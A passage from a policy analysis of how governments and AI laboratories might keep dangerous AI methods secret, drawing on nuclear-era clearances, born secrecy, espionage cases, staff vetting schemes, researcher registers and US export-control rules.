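| Energy Department, Secret, early 2025 | 96 | Fastest 90% |
| Defence contractors, Top Secret, 2026 | 243 | All |
| Defence contractors, Secret, 2026 | 197 | All |

The 243 days consist of 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. The government's target for the most sensitive posts is 75 days in total.

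The government could handle the number of clearances that AI experts would need. The Energy Department decided about 9,300 initial Top Secret cases for contractors in 2025. The government's main investigating agency carried out about 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026), and it now has nearly four million people in its main continuous vetting service. Investigating all of the roughly 10,000 technical staff at the leading AI laboratories would add about 7% to one year's Top Secret investigations.

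The fees would also be small by the standards of the AI industry. A Top Secret investigation has cost agencies between $5,000 and $6,000 in recent years, so 10,000 investigations would cost $50 million to $60 million. Lost working time probably costs more. A Pentagon official told NISPPAC that an Air Force trial had cut the time for one step, giving contractors access to certain intelligence material, by 60% to 80%, and that this recovered about $100 million a year in lost work.

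### Watching people in the most sensitive posts

Some Department of Energy jobs require more than a Q clearance. The department's *What Is the HRP?* describes the Human Reliability Program, which covers people who handle nuclear explosives or large quantities of weapons material, or who know the weak points in how the department protects these items in transit. They must requalify every twelve months, which involves a medical assessment, an interview with a psychologist, a supervisor's review, a check of the security file, and at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year. Anyone who has taken a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible.

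Members must report worrying behaviour in colleagues, including money trouble, uncontrolled anger or an unexplained change of mood. Members must stop the work immediately and stay out of the area if a supervisor has credible evidence that they are unreliable. Suspension alone does not reduce their pay, which presumably makes colleagues more willing to report. Someone who loses certification has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing.

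The programme mostly covers people who could steal or misuse a physical object, and people are not included just because they know how to design a weapon. An AI company could use similar checks for the few employees who can copy a model's weights. Those checks would do less to control a researcher who remembers an algorithm.

### Fuchs and Khan

The best-known failure of nuclear vetting is Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet programme a detailed description of the American bomb. Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. The British security service, MI5, had a report of his politics but cleared him for atomic research in 1941, when his skills were badly needed. American officials accepted Britain's assurance about him when he joined the Manhattan Project, and he worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. MI5 reviewed him again after the war and left him in a senior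 post. American codebreakers reading old Soviet messages found the lead that exposed him, and he confessed in January 1950.

A modern investigator would give Fuchs's communist past far more weight. But he spied out of conviction, so a credit check would have found nothing, and his colleagues thought he was quiet and reliable. Continuous vetting is better at detecting debts, arrests and drinking than at detecting a well-behaved person who believes in another cause.

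In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He had only a limited clearance, yet he visited the enrichment plant and in 1974 spent about two weeks there translating secret centrifuge designs. A colleague became suspicious and reported him. The firm moved him to other work in 1975, and he left for Pakistan that December with the knowledge he needed to start an enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had not been properly served.

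Khan's managers let him see material that Dutch officials had not cleared him to see, because he was useful and spoke the right languages. The same thing could easily happen at AI companies, which also rely on contractors, cloud providers and visiting researchers.

### Oppenheimer and the use of vetting against dissent

J. Robert Oppenheimer led Los Alamos during the war and then chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, citing both his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his old communist associations, most of which it had known about when it cleared him in 1947.

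A three-member board held hearings on J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in April and May 1954. The FBI had tapped his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the secret documents used against him. The board found him loyal and discreet with secrets but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed, four to one, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. In 2022 the Energy Secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

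Today's procedures give people more protection. In one year, the Pentagon's hearings office reviewed 1,024 formal statements of the reasons for denying or revoking a contractor's clearance and rejected 90 of them as factually or legally wrong. But since 1988 the Supreme Court has treated clearance decisions as largely a matter for the executive, and presidents can still use that power against critics. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearances of former intelligence officials who had signed a political letter during the 2020 election campaign. In March 2026, contractors with such people on their boards told NISPPAC, a federal advisory committee on industrial security, that they had still received no formal guidance.

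Some of the AI researchers best able to judge whether a system is dangerous also criticise their employers or the government in public. If losing a clearance meant losing the right to work in the field, many of them would probably keep quiet.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Only one court has directly considered born secrecy, in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out the main idea behind the hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish his explanation. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. It accepted that much of the information was already public, but argued that nobody had put these particular ideas together in print.

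Courts rarely let the government stop a publication in advance. Since the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government has had to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In March 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin decided that publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb might meet that standard and issued a preliminary injunction against it.

The injunction held for about six months. During that time, a researcher found closely related information in reports that officials had declassified by mistake and put on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who followed the subject, set out the design in a letter to a senator, and the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

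The law survived because no higher court ruled on it. The injunction stopped one magazine but not other people who were equally curious. The lawsuit probably increased the damage, since people could infer from it that Morland was roughly right. Mark and Scher similarly say that officials often avoid prosecuting leaks because a trial can confirm or reveal more secrets.

### What changes when the subject is AI

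The government was the only customer for nuclear weapons work, so it could make clearance a condition of the job even at the laboratories that private contractors ran. Frontier AI companies make their money by selling products to the public, and the research that officials would want to classify goes into those products. A company could put sensitive work in a closed unit, but contractors told NISPPAC, a federal advisory committee on industrial security, that they wait 12 to 18 months for approval of secure facilities. Rival laboratories have recently caught up with the best AI models in less time than that.

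Secrecy was also only one of several barriers to a bomb, since anyone with a design still had to produce the nuclear material. Mark and Scher suggest that Restricted Data may deserve some credit for the absence of any publicly known case of a non-state group with a nuclear weapon. That may be true, but the scarcity of the material explains this absence at least as well. If general AI needed only thirty chips, secrecy about the algorithm would be almost the only barrier, and the kind of leak that was survivable with nuclear weapons might not be survivable with AI.

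Staffing would also be difficult. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), an Institute for Law & AI study of how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, found that the necessary clearances are often open only to citizens, which excludes a significant part of the expert workforce in America. It also found that rules on past drug use could deter or disqualify others, especially in Silicon Valley. The Manhattan Project was less strict. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the first reactor experiment in 1942. Later weapons laboratories could insist on citizens because they had decades to train them, which an AI programme would not have.

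Finally, nuclear weapons have no ordinary civilian use, whereas a method that makes AI training cheaper helps hospitals, banks and translators as much as it helps anyone trying to build something dangerous. Congress had to loosen even the nuclear law after eight years to allow for power stations. AI also has a far larger open literature than nuclear physics had in 1946, and officials cannot withdraw it.

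AI systems can also produce secret information themselves. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's weights could count as born secret if people could extract nuclear design information from them. By the same reasoning, if an AI research agent rediscovered a restricted algorithm, the company running it might possess that algorithm illegally before any employee had read it.

### The case for a narrow secret

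These difficulties mostly affect plans to classify AI research broadly. A law covering only algorithms that would let a small group build general AI with very little hardware would affect very few researchers.

The best historical support for such a law predates nuclear secrecy laws. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back several papers, including a measurement showing that pure graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Mark and Scher quote an official history that suggests the German programme might have gone quite differently if the American result had been public. Some historians are less convinced, because German officials seem to have learned that impurities were to blame and judged pure graphite too expensive. But if the story is even partly right, withholding that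 measurement had more effect than keeping most later secrets.

A secret is also easier to keep when few people know it. Suppose each person who knows an algorithm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak in five years is then about 78% with 300 people and about 14% with 30. The rate is invented, but the comparison shows how much a narrow definition of what is secret could help.

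Born secrecy would also have an advantage over registers and clearances, because it would bind even an inventor unknown to officials, provided the inventor knows about the law and wants to obey it.

The history of the hydrogen bomb suggests how long such a law might delay a capable rival. American scientists found the key idea for the bomb in early 1951, a year after Fuchs's arrest, and tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested its own version three years later. An unfamiliar AI algorithm might stay secret for about as long. An improvement to today's language models probably would not, because many laboratories are already looking for the same improvements.

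American courts could still block the plan. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, though probably not weights. A ban on publishing an algorithm would have to pass the same test as the government's attempt to block the Pentagon Papers. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government could point to bombs that had already exploded, but it could only predict the danger of an untested algorithm. Mark and Scher also conclude that no agency has the authority to classify AI research, so Congress would have to pass a new law. A judge might well accept an injunction against one working algorithm if strong evidence supported the injunction, but probably not a ban on a whole field.

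### Defining the secret without revealing it

The law would have to tell researchers what they may not publish, but a precise definition would also show everyone else where to look. The Atomic Energy Act largely avoids this problem by naming a broad subject, "design of atomic weapons", which reveals nothing about how to design one. The government even publishes lists of topics and key words to help staff recognise secret documents that lack the proper markings, such as *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists).

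Restricting a broad subject works less well for AI. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty to stop dangerous AI development, names five classes of restricted research, including improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, training methods suited to consumer hardware, and any approach to AI beyond machine learning. Naming these classes reveals no secrets, but they cover much of what AI companies do every day, as well as academic work that will never endanger anyone. That breadth suits a treaty meant to halt the field, but not a government that wants to restrict one algorithm and leave the rest free.

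Officials could instead define the class by results, for example as any method that reaches a given ability with a tenth of the compute previously needed. Such a definition would reveal nothing about how the method works. However, ordinary progress is estimated to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so it would reach a fixed threshold in about two years at the low rate and seven months at the high one. If officials kept updating the threshold to match current practice, researchers could legally publish the same tenfold gain in several smaller steps. Inventors would also often learn that their work was secret only after running the experiment, perhaps with colleagues watching.

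Another possibility is a vague public law with a secret annex that names the restricted techniques. Cleared employees could read and follow the annex, but outsiders could not, and a court would be reluctant to punish someone for breaking a rule they were not allowed to see. The treaty draft would let researchers ask an international body whether their work falls in a restricted class, but the answers could also reveal restricted information. Someone with twenty untested ideas could submit them all. If only one was refused, they would learn that it was the one worth pursuing. The Energy Department faces the same risk, so it forbids cleared staff to confirm or deny published claims about weapons design.

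Officials could make a delay less revealing by also delaying some harmless papers, or by answering only after a fixed wait. Patent law offers a more developed version of this approach. Inventors submit their work in private, and the government can order them to keep it secret. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that officials have issued hundreds of such orders for inventions in cryptography. Inventors submit their work because they want a patent, but AI researchers usually just post a paper. A government that wanted to see their work first would have to require submission by law or give them a reason to wait, such as a large payment for an algorithm it decides to keep secret.

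## Vetting and registering researchers at AI laboratories

American AI companies mostly decide for themselves how closely to investigate the people they hire. The federal government has offered to help with vetting, but companies can decline. Some proposals would tighten checks as a person's access grows, bar some nationalities, or require researchers to register with an authority. These checks can catch some spies and thieves, but they also cast suspicion on many innocent people. They do very little to prevent harm from a loyal team whose authorised project is dangerous.

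### How companies watch their own staff

AI companies have started hiring people to catch spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. If everyone Anthropic hired in those three years has stayed, it has about one counterintelligence employee for every 90 staff.

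Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies who now work in "internal risk" roles, watching its own employees, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

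In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities, which background checks are good at exposing. The company also warned that foreign states and competitors might put pressure on staff after they join. A check at hiring can't detect pressure that hasn't started, which is one reason to keep monitoring staff after hiring.

### The listening device at OpenAI

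On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, a lesser charge than espionage.

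Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan had exchanged messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. OpenAI fired him and has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

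No court has tried these claims. A magistrate first kept Alfozan in custody, and a court later released him on a $1 million bond. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that his lawyer looks forward to defending the case. Prosecutors asked a judge on 25 November to send him back to jail, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

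If the allegations are true, OpenAI's hiring checks missed Alfozan, and those at Meta, where he had worked before, may have missed him too. A review of his foreign contacts might have turned up the royal correspondent, but probably only if Alfozan had mentioned him, since employers can't normally read their staff's private messages. OpenAI seems to have caught Alfozan because somebody noticed an odd object behind a television and there were cameras nearby.

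### Checks that grow with access

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect America's most advanced AI (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The help the agencies may give includes "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and securing data centres. The agencies had 120 days to set up the partnerships, a period that ended about a week before Alfozan's arrest.

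Trump did not specify what the vetting help would involve. Checking names against intelligence files that companies cannot see would probably be the most useful kind. But the memorandum does not require any company to do anything, so a government that relied on it to control dangerous research would have no way to compel a laboratory that refused.

Writing in Just Security in July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel proposed a scheme for vetting employees at AI laboratories. They focused on foreign employees because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Companies would investigate employees more thoroughly if their access could do more harm.

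| What the employee can do | What the company checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which covers most staff | Immigration or citizenship status, and whether the person's name is on a government list of restricted parties |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear abilities | The person's "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
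| Copy raw model weights or switch off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and the factors officials weigh for security clearances, such as foreign influence and money trouble |

The term "substantive contacts" comes from American arms export rules. It covers regular travel to the countries in question, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and any other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on. Many immigrants visit their parents every year, so a reviewer has to judge which contacts matter.

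This grading works well for protecting finished models, but if general AI could be trained on a few dozen chips, the most dangerous thing a laboratory has might be a training method. A researcher who understands that method may never touch the weights of a large model, and so could be placed in the table's middle or even top row. Companies would have to grade people by what they know as well as by which systems they can access. Export law also gives companies no reason to vet American citizens, who can sell secrets as easily as foreign nationals can.

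*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter scheme that covers all staff. Security Level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable governments. The standard describes such an opponent as equivalent to 1,000 experts who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. A task force of company and government security specialists wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach this level within six months of deciding to.

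The standard divides staff into five sensitivity levels. People at the lowest level get baseline checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the top two levels, investigators interview the employee and the people who vouch for them. People at the highest level are also closely monitored and face limits on what they may do after leaving the job. They may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, but never alone. Two people must approve any critical operation on a protected model.

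In addition to vetting staff, Thiergart and colleagues would cut the most sensitive computers off from outside networks and physically limit how fast data can leave, so that even a successful spy could not quickly send out a model's weights. They also want to protect research methods, but a limit on data transfer cannot stop someone who can remember an algorithm. Protecting methods therefore depends more on checks on people.

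They also leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough, or whether the government will have to take part, perhaps under a new law. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national push towards the same standard, with personnel security among the main tasks. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat security at frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to companies as a business decision. Voluntary help suits companies that already want to be careful, but the case for making vetting compulsory is fairly strong, because vetting slows hiring and a company that does it thoroughly could lose recruits to one that does not.

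### What California law allows

Most leading American laboratories are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act restricts employers that pay an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background. As Just Security explains, the employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report.

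These duties make sense for a report on an applicant's driving record but are awkward when the report concerns possible ties to a foreign intelligence service, because a real agent would learn what the investigators knew. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can therefore prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

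Khawam and Schnabel suggest two remedies. Federal officials could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state rules for a small set of sensitive AI jobs. Either would help investigators, but a wrongly suspected employee would have no report to correct. Oppenheimer's lawyers had the same difficulty in 1954. An independent reviewer with access to the secret file would reduce this problem but cause some delay.

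### Ten spies among 5,000 people

When spies are rare, even a good check flags mostly innocent people. Suppose 5,000 people work at a group of laboratories and ten of them are spies. A check that catches 80% of the spies and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag eight spies and about 100 innocent people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 100 | 4,890 | 4,990 |
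| Total | 108 | 4,892 | 5,000 |

Only 8 of the 108 flagged people, or about 7%, are spies. If the company fired everyone the check flagged, it would lose about twelve innocent employees for each spy it removed. The check is still useful, because about one in 2,450 of the employees who pass is a spy, compared with one in 500 of all employees before the check.

A second check on the 108 people would help if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would flag about six of the eight spies and two of the 100 innocent people, so most of those still under suspicion would be guilty. However, the two checks together would miss nearly four of the original ten spies. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a brother in a foreign army would look suspicious to both sets of investigators.

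Continuous vetting produces more false alarms than a single check. If the company repeats the check every year and each year's errors are independent, nearly a tenth of the innocent staff, around 480 people, will come under suspicion at least once in five years.

These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Catching 80% of spies seems optimistic, given that British and American officials cleared Fuchs repeatedly. If there were one spy among the 5,000, about one in 126 flagged people would be a spy. So many false alarms are a good argument for grading staff by access. If only 200 people can copy the weights or know a critical method, a 2% error rate flags about four innocent people, few enough for a company to investigate properly before it takes anything away from them.

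### Individual assessment or a bar by nationality

A government could exclude certain nationalities instead of investigating people one by one. In 2025 a group of Republican senators led by Tom Cotton proposed a bill to bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the Energy Department's national laboratories unless officials granted a waiver. Congress had already passed a narrower ban for the nuclear weapons laboratories in late 2024. About 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the national laboratories in fiscal 2023, including about 8,000 from China or Russia.

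AI companies nearly faced a similar rule in June 2026. Just Security cites a report in The Information that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models but had dropped the idea after companies objected. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to release its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone outside the company and for its own foreign staff. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

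Supporters of a bar can point out that it is cheap and hard to evade. It also covers loyal people whose relatives a foreign government can threaten. It would apply to some real cases, such as that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and of stealing the company's AI trade secrets.

But a bar is a blunt check. Suppose the barred countries supply 1,000 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example and seven of the ten spies. The rule removes those seven along with 993 innocent people, ten times as many as the individual check flagged. It also excludes them outright, whereas the individual check only sends the people it flags for a closer look. The senators' list would not have covered Alfozan, because Saudi Arabia is not on it, or Fuchs, who was a British subject when he reached Los Alamos. A foreign intelligence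 service that knew the list would recruit people from other countries.

The loss would be larger in AI than in most fields, because many elite researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China. Some of those excluded would presumably take their skills to a rival. Individual assessment therefore seems better for most AI work. A bar might be defensible for a few posts, such as those with direct access to the weights of the most dangerous models, because few people would lose their jobs and a single theft could be very serious.

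### What a register adds

Registration only puts people on an official list. The US government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* describes vetting as the means of making and maintaining a "trust determination". A licence is permission to do the work, which an authority can refuse or take away. In the United States, a lobbyist for a foreign government has to register with the Department of Justice but doesn't need anyone's approval, whereas a doctor needs a licence.

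With a register of AI researchers, officials would know who the experts are and where they work. They could notice, for example, if twenty specialists left for the same unknown start-up in one month. The register would not show whether any of the twenty was dishonest.

The United States already requires registration and vetting for scientists who handle "select agents", several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins that include anthrax and the Ebola virus. An institution that wants to hold one must register with the health or agriculture authorities and name everyone who will have access. The FBI then checks each person against a fixed list of disqualifications. These include serious criminal convictions, illegal drug use and, except for permanent residents, citizenship of a country the government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous agents,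 the institution must also judge whether each person is suitable before granting access, and continue to monitor them afterwards.

More than 200 institutions work under these rules, so such a system can operate across universities, companies and government laboratories. But registration depends on access to a physical material. A microbiologist who knows how to grow anthrax but has none does not have to register, and one who gives up the work drops off the list. The closest AI equivalent would register approved institutions and name the staff with access to certain models or methods, but it would not cover former employees who remember what they learned.

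The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 show how a list of names can help and where it falls short. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at an army laboratory and used access records to narrow down the suspects. It concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist there who was authorized to use the flask. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not conclusive. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts judged that his medical history should have disqualified him from such work. If the FBI was right, the authorities knew who he was and what he had access to, but nobody with the power to remove him had looked closely enough.

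South Korea comes closer to listing people for their skill. A 2022 special act on strategic industries covers technologies such as semiconductors, displays and batteries. Companies that hold a designated technology can have their key engineers designated as specialists. The companies can then sign contracts with these engineers that restrict them from moving to foreign competitors, and can ask the government for their entry and exit records. Because the system works through employers, it reaches engineers whose companies want to keep them, but is much less useful for finding someone who works alone.

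In NSPM-11, Trump told officials to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts who could help the government when needed. The reserve would be a kind of voluntary list. The chance of interesting work gives people a reason to join, but those a regulator most wants to find have little reason to volunteer.

An international ban on dangerous AI research would need a more complete system. In 2025, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement under which each country would have an agency that keeps in contact with researchers working close to the forbidden subjects. Under the draft, inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors inside organisations. This falls short of a universal register, but an agency could hardly keep in contact with these researchers without a list of them. The technical staff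 of the leading laboratories would be few enough to list, but there would be too many outsiders who might invent a new learning algorithm to list them all.

A register of everyone who can build frontier AI would be worth stealing, because foreign recruiters could use the names, employers and addresses in it. In 2015 the American government admitted that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people from its background-check files. A register can hold much less about each person than a vetting file does, which limits the damage from a theft, but the names alone would be useful to a recruiter.

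American courts might also object to a register based on what people know or say. In 1945 the Supreme Court overturned the punishment of a union leader who had made a recruiting speech in Texas without first registering as an organiser. A requirement to register only people with access to particular models would be easier to defend.

### Loyal people doing dangerous work

Vetting screens for people who might betray their employer. RUSI's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* defines personnel security as protecting organisations from the harmful actions of trusted insiders. If a company decides to train a system that turns out to be uncontrollable, the employees who train it are following their managers' instructions, and each of them could pass the strictest check in the Security Level 5 standard.

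In May 1946, Louis Slotin, a trusted physicist at Los Alamos, was demonstrating an authorised experiment in which he lowered a metal shell over a plutonium core and used a screwdriver to keep a gap between them. Colleagues had warned him that the method was dangerous. The screwdriver slipped, and he died of radiation exposure nine days later. Investigating his loyalty, debts and foreign contacts would not have revealed this danger.

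Requiring two people to approve critical operations may stop one careless employee, but it is a much weaker safeguard when both want the same result or are hurrying to beat a competitor. To catch a reckless project, someone has to examine the planned training run, understand the method well enough to see what might go wrong, and have the authority to stop the run.

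## Export rules on expertise

American law can restrict what experts teach as well as where they work. Once the Commerce Department puts technical knowledge on its control list, a company may need a licence to share it with a foreign employee, even in a California office. But these rules do not apply to published work, and no entry on the list seems to cover general methods for training AI. Separate rules on chip factories and nuclear technology restrict the work itself, which officials can observe more easily than conversations.

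### When a conversation counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules for goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Its *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exporting to include releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The definition leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A laboratory could therefore let a foreign employee run a controlled program whose source code the employee may not read.

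Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that, for export controls, Congress defined "technology" as information, "in tangible or intangible form", that is necessary to develop, produce or use a product, a program or another technology. What an engineer remembers about a manufacturing step can qualify just as a blueprint can.

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a person releases technology by discussing it with a foreigner in speech or writing, or by letting a foreigner inspect something that reveals it. A laboratory tour counts only if the visitor could learn something controlled from it. This definition could cover visits like those that taught British scientists to build TEA lasers in the 1970s.

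Nearly every foreigner in the United States counts as a foreign person, including tourists, students and visiting researchers. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* list the exceptions: naturalized citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with political asylum.

BIS treats a release as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A researcher who was born in China and later became Canadian therefore counts as Canadian. The separate rules for military technology, known as ITAR, are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat the release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

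A deemed export needs a licence only if BIS controls the technology for the recipient's country, or has specifically restricted the recipient or the intended use. A Chinese graduate student can learn most ordinary engineering without a licence.

### Licences and technology control plans

When a company needs a licence, it must apply separately for each employee and include the person's résumé, according to Just Security. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Nationals of some partner countries can use licence exceptions, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception.

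Licensing could be slow for an AI laboratory. In 2022, 38% of elite AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China. At that share, a core team of 31, the size of DeepSeek's, would include about 12 such people. The laboratory would need a licence for each of the 12 who was still a Chinese citizen and had no green card.

Companies that handle controlled know-how usually write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see it and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. At an AI company, this could mean that a senior manager is responsible for the plan, the code for a controlled method is kept in a restricted repository, and only screened staff may enter the room where the team works. The company would also teach staff what they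 may discuss and with whom, and periodically check whether they follow the rules.

Information security must change for AI because an internal model can generate controlled information that nobody has stored. An employee who tests whether a model can help with chemical weapons might receive such information in an answer. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that laboratories record what staff ask internal models and what the models produce. They would also bar Chinese nationals from some weapons tests, because the policy under the military rules is to refuse licences for them.

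A log is good evidence about files and model outputs. It is much weaker evidence about what two colleagues discussed on a walk.

### The Roth case

J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, is the best-known academic to go to prison for sharing technical data with foreign students. He worked on an Air Force project that used plasma to help control the flight of small drones. A company with ties to the university held the contract, and Roth employed a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student on the research.

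Roth had at first tried to divide the work, with an American student handling the restricted data and the Chinese student doing the rest. The division broke down as team members shared their results. In 2006 Roth also travelled to China with project documents and had a paper sent to him there through a Chinese professor's email account. The university's export control officer had warned him about the rules before he left.

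A jury convicted Roth in 2008 and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. He lost his appeal in 2011. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the government's list of military technology.

Prosecutors charged Roth under the military rules, which are harsher than the BIS rules that would apply to most AI work. The case still shows that the government will prosecute a scientist for teaching students in an American laboratory. It also shows how much such a prosecution depends on written evidence, which in Roth's case included a contract, reports, emails and a warning from his own university. Prosecutors would have had very little evidence if he had explained a single idea to one student in private.

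### Published work and fundamental research

The BIS rules do not cover information that is already public, apart from some encryption code. They also exclude fundamental research, which BIS describes as research intended for publication, even if no journal accepts it. Most university work on AI therefore needs no licence, whoever takes part.

Institutions can lose this protection by accepting secrecy. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) tells its researchers that the exclusion applies only if they intend to publish and have accepted no limits on publication or access to the work. Such limits include a sponsor's right to approve the paper and a ban on foreign team members. BIS says a result becomes subject to the export rules if a company or university decides to keep it proprietary.

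Oddly, publishing a dangerous AI method can free it from these rules. If BIS has put a company's secret training algorithm on its control list, the company may need a licence to explain it to one Chinese employee. But if the company posts the algorithm on the internet, where every laboratory in China can read it, the rules no longer apply to it.

The exclusions suit the technologies the rules were meant to protect better than they suit AI. A company that makes jet engines has a strong commercial reason to keep its methods secret, so the government needs to worry mainly about sales, theft and foreign staff. AI researchers have often wanted to publish, and some companies release whole models. For a government worried about one algorithm, the exclusion for published work, which born secrecy under the Atomic Energy Act lacks, is therefore probably the largest gap in the export rules.

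### Rules on what Americans may do abroad

Deemed-export rules restrict sharing information. Some other rules restrict the work a person may do, whether or not they share any secrets. BIS notes that its regulations limit certain activities of "U.S. persons" wherever they are.

In October 2022, BIS used this power against China's chip industry. US citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States now needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. "Support" included shipping or servicing equipment and arranging for others to do so, even if the equipment contained nothing American. BIS later exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

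Within days, the rule led ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, to tell its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A factory's engineers appear on payrolls, contracts and visitor lists, so a company that ignored the rule would have run an obvious risk of being caught.

An older rule, Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations, requires authorisation before Americans help with certain nuclear activities abroad, including reactors and the production of nuclear material. The rule counts instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting as assistance. Work in many friendly countries has a standing authorisation, but work in China needs specific approval from the Secretary of Energy. Like the BIS rules, Part 810 exempts public information and fundamental research.

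Part 810 also covers people who recruit experts. Allen Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalised American citizen, arranged for experts in the United States to help a Chinese state nuclear company without authorisation. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received two years in prison. An AI version of Part 810 could apply to someone who hired American researchers for a foreign laboratory. Investigators could then look for payments and travel instead of reconstructing what anyone had said.

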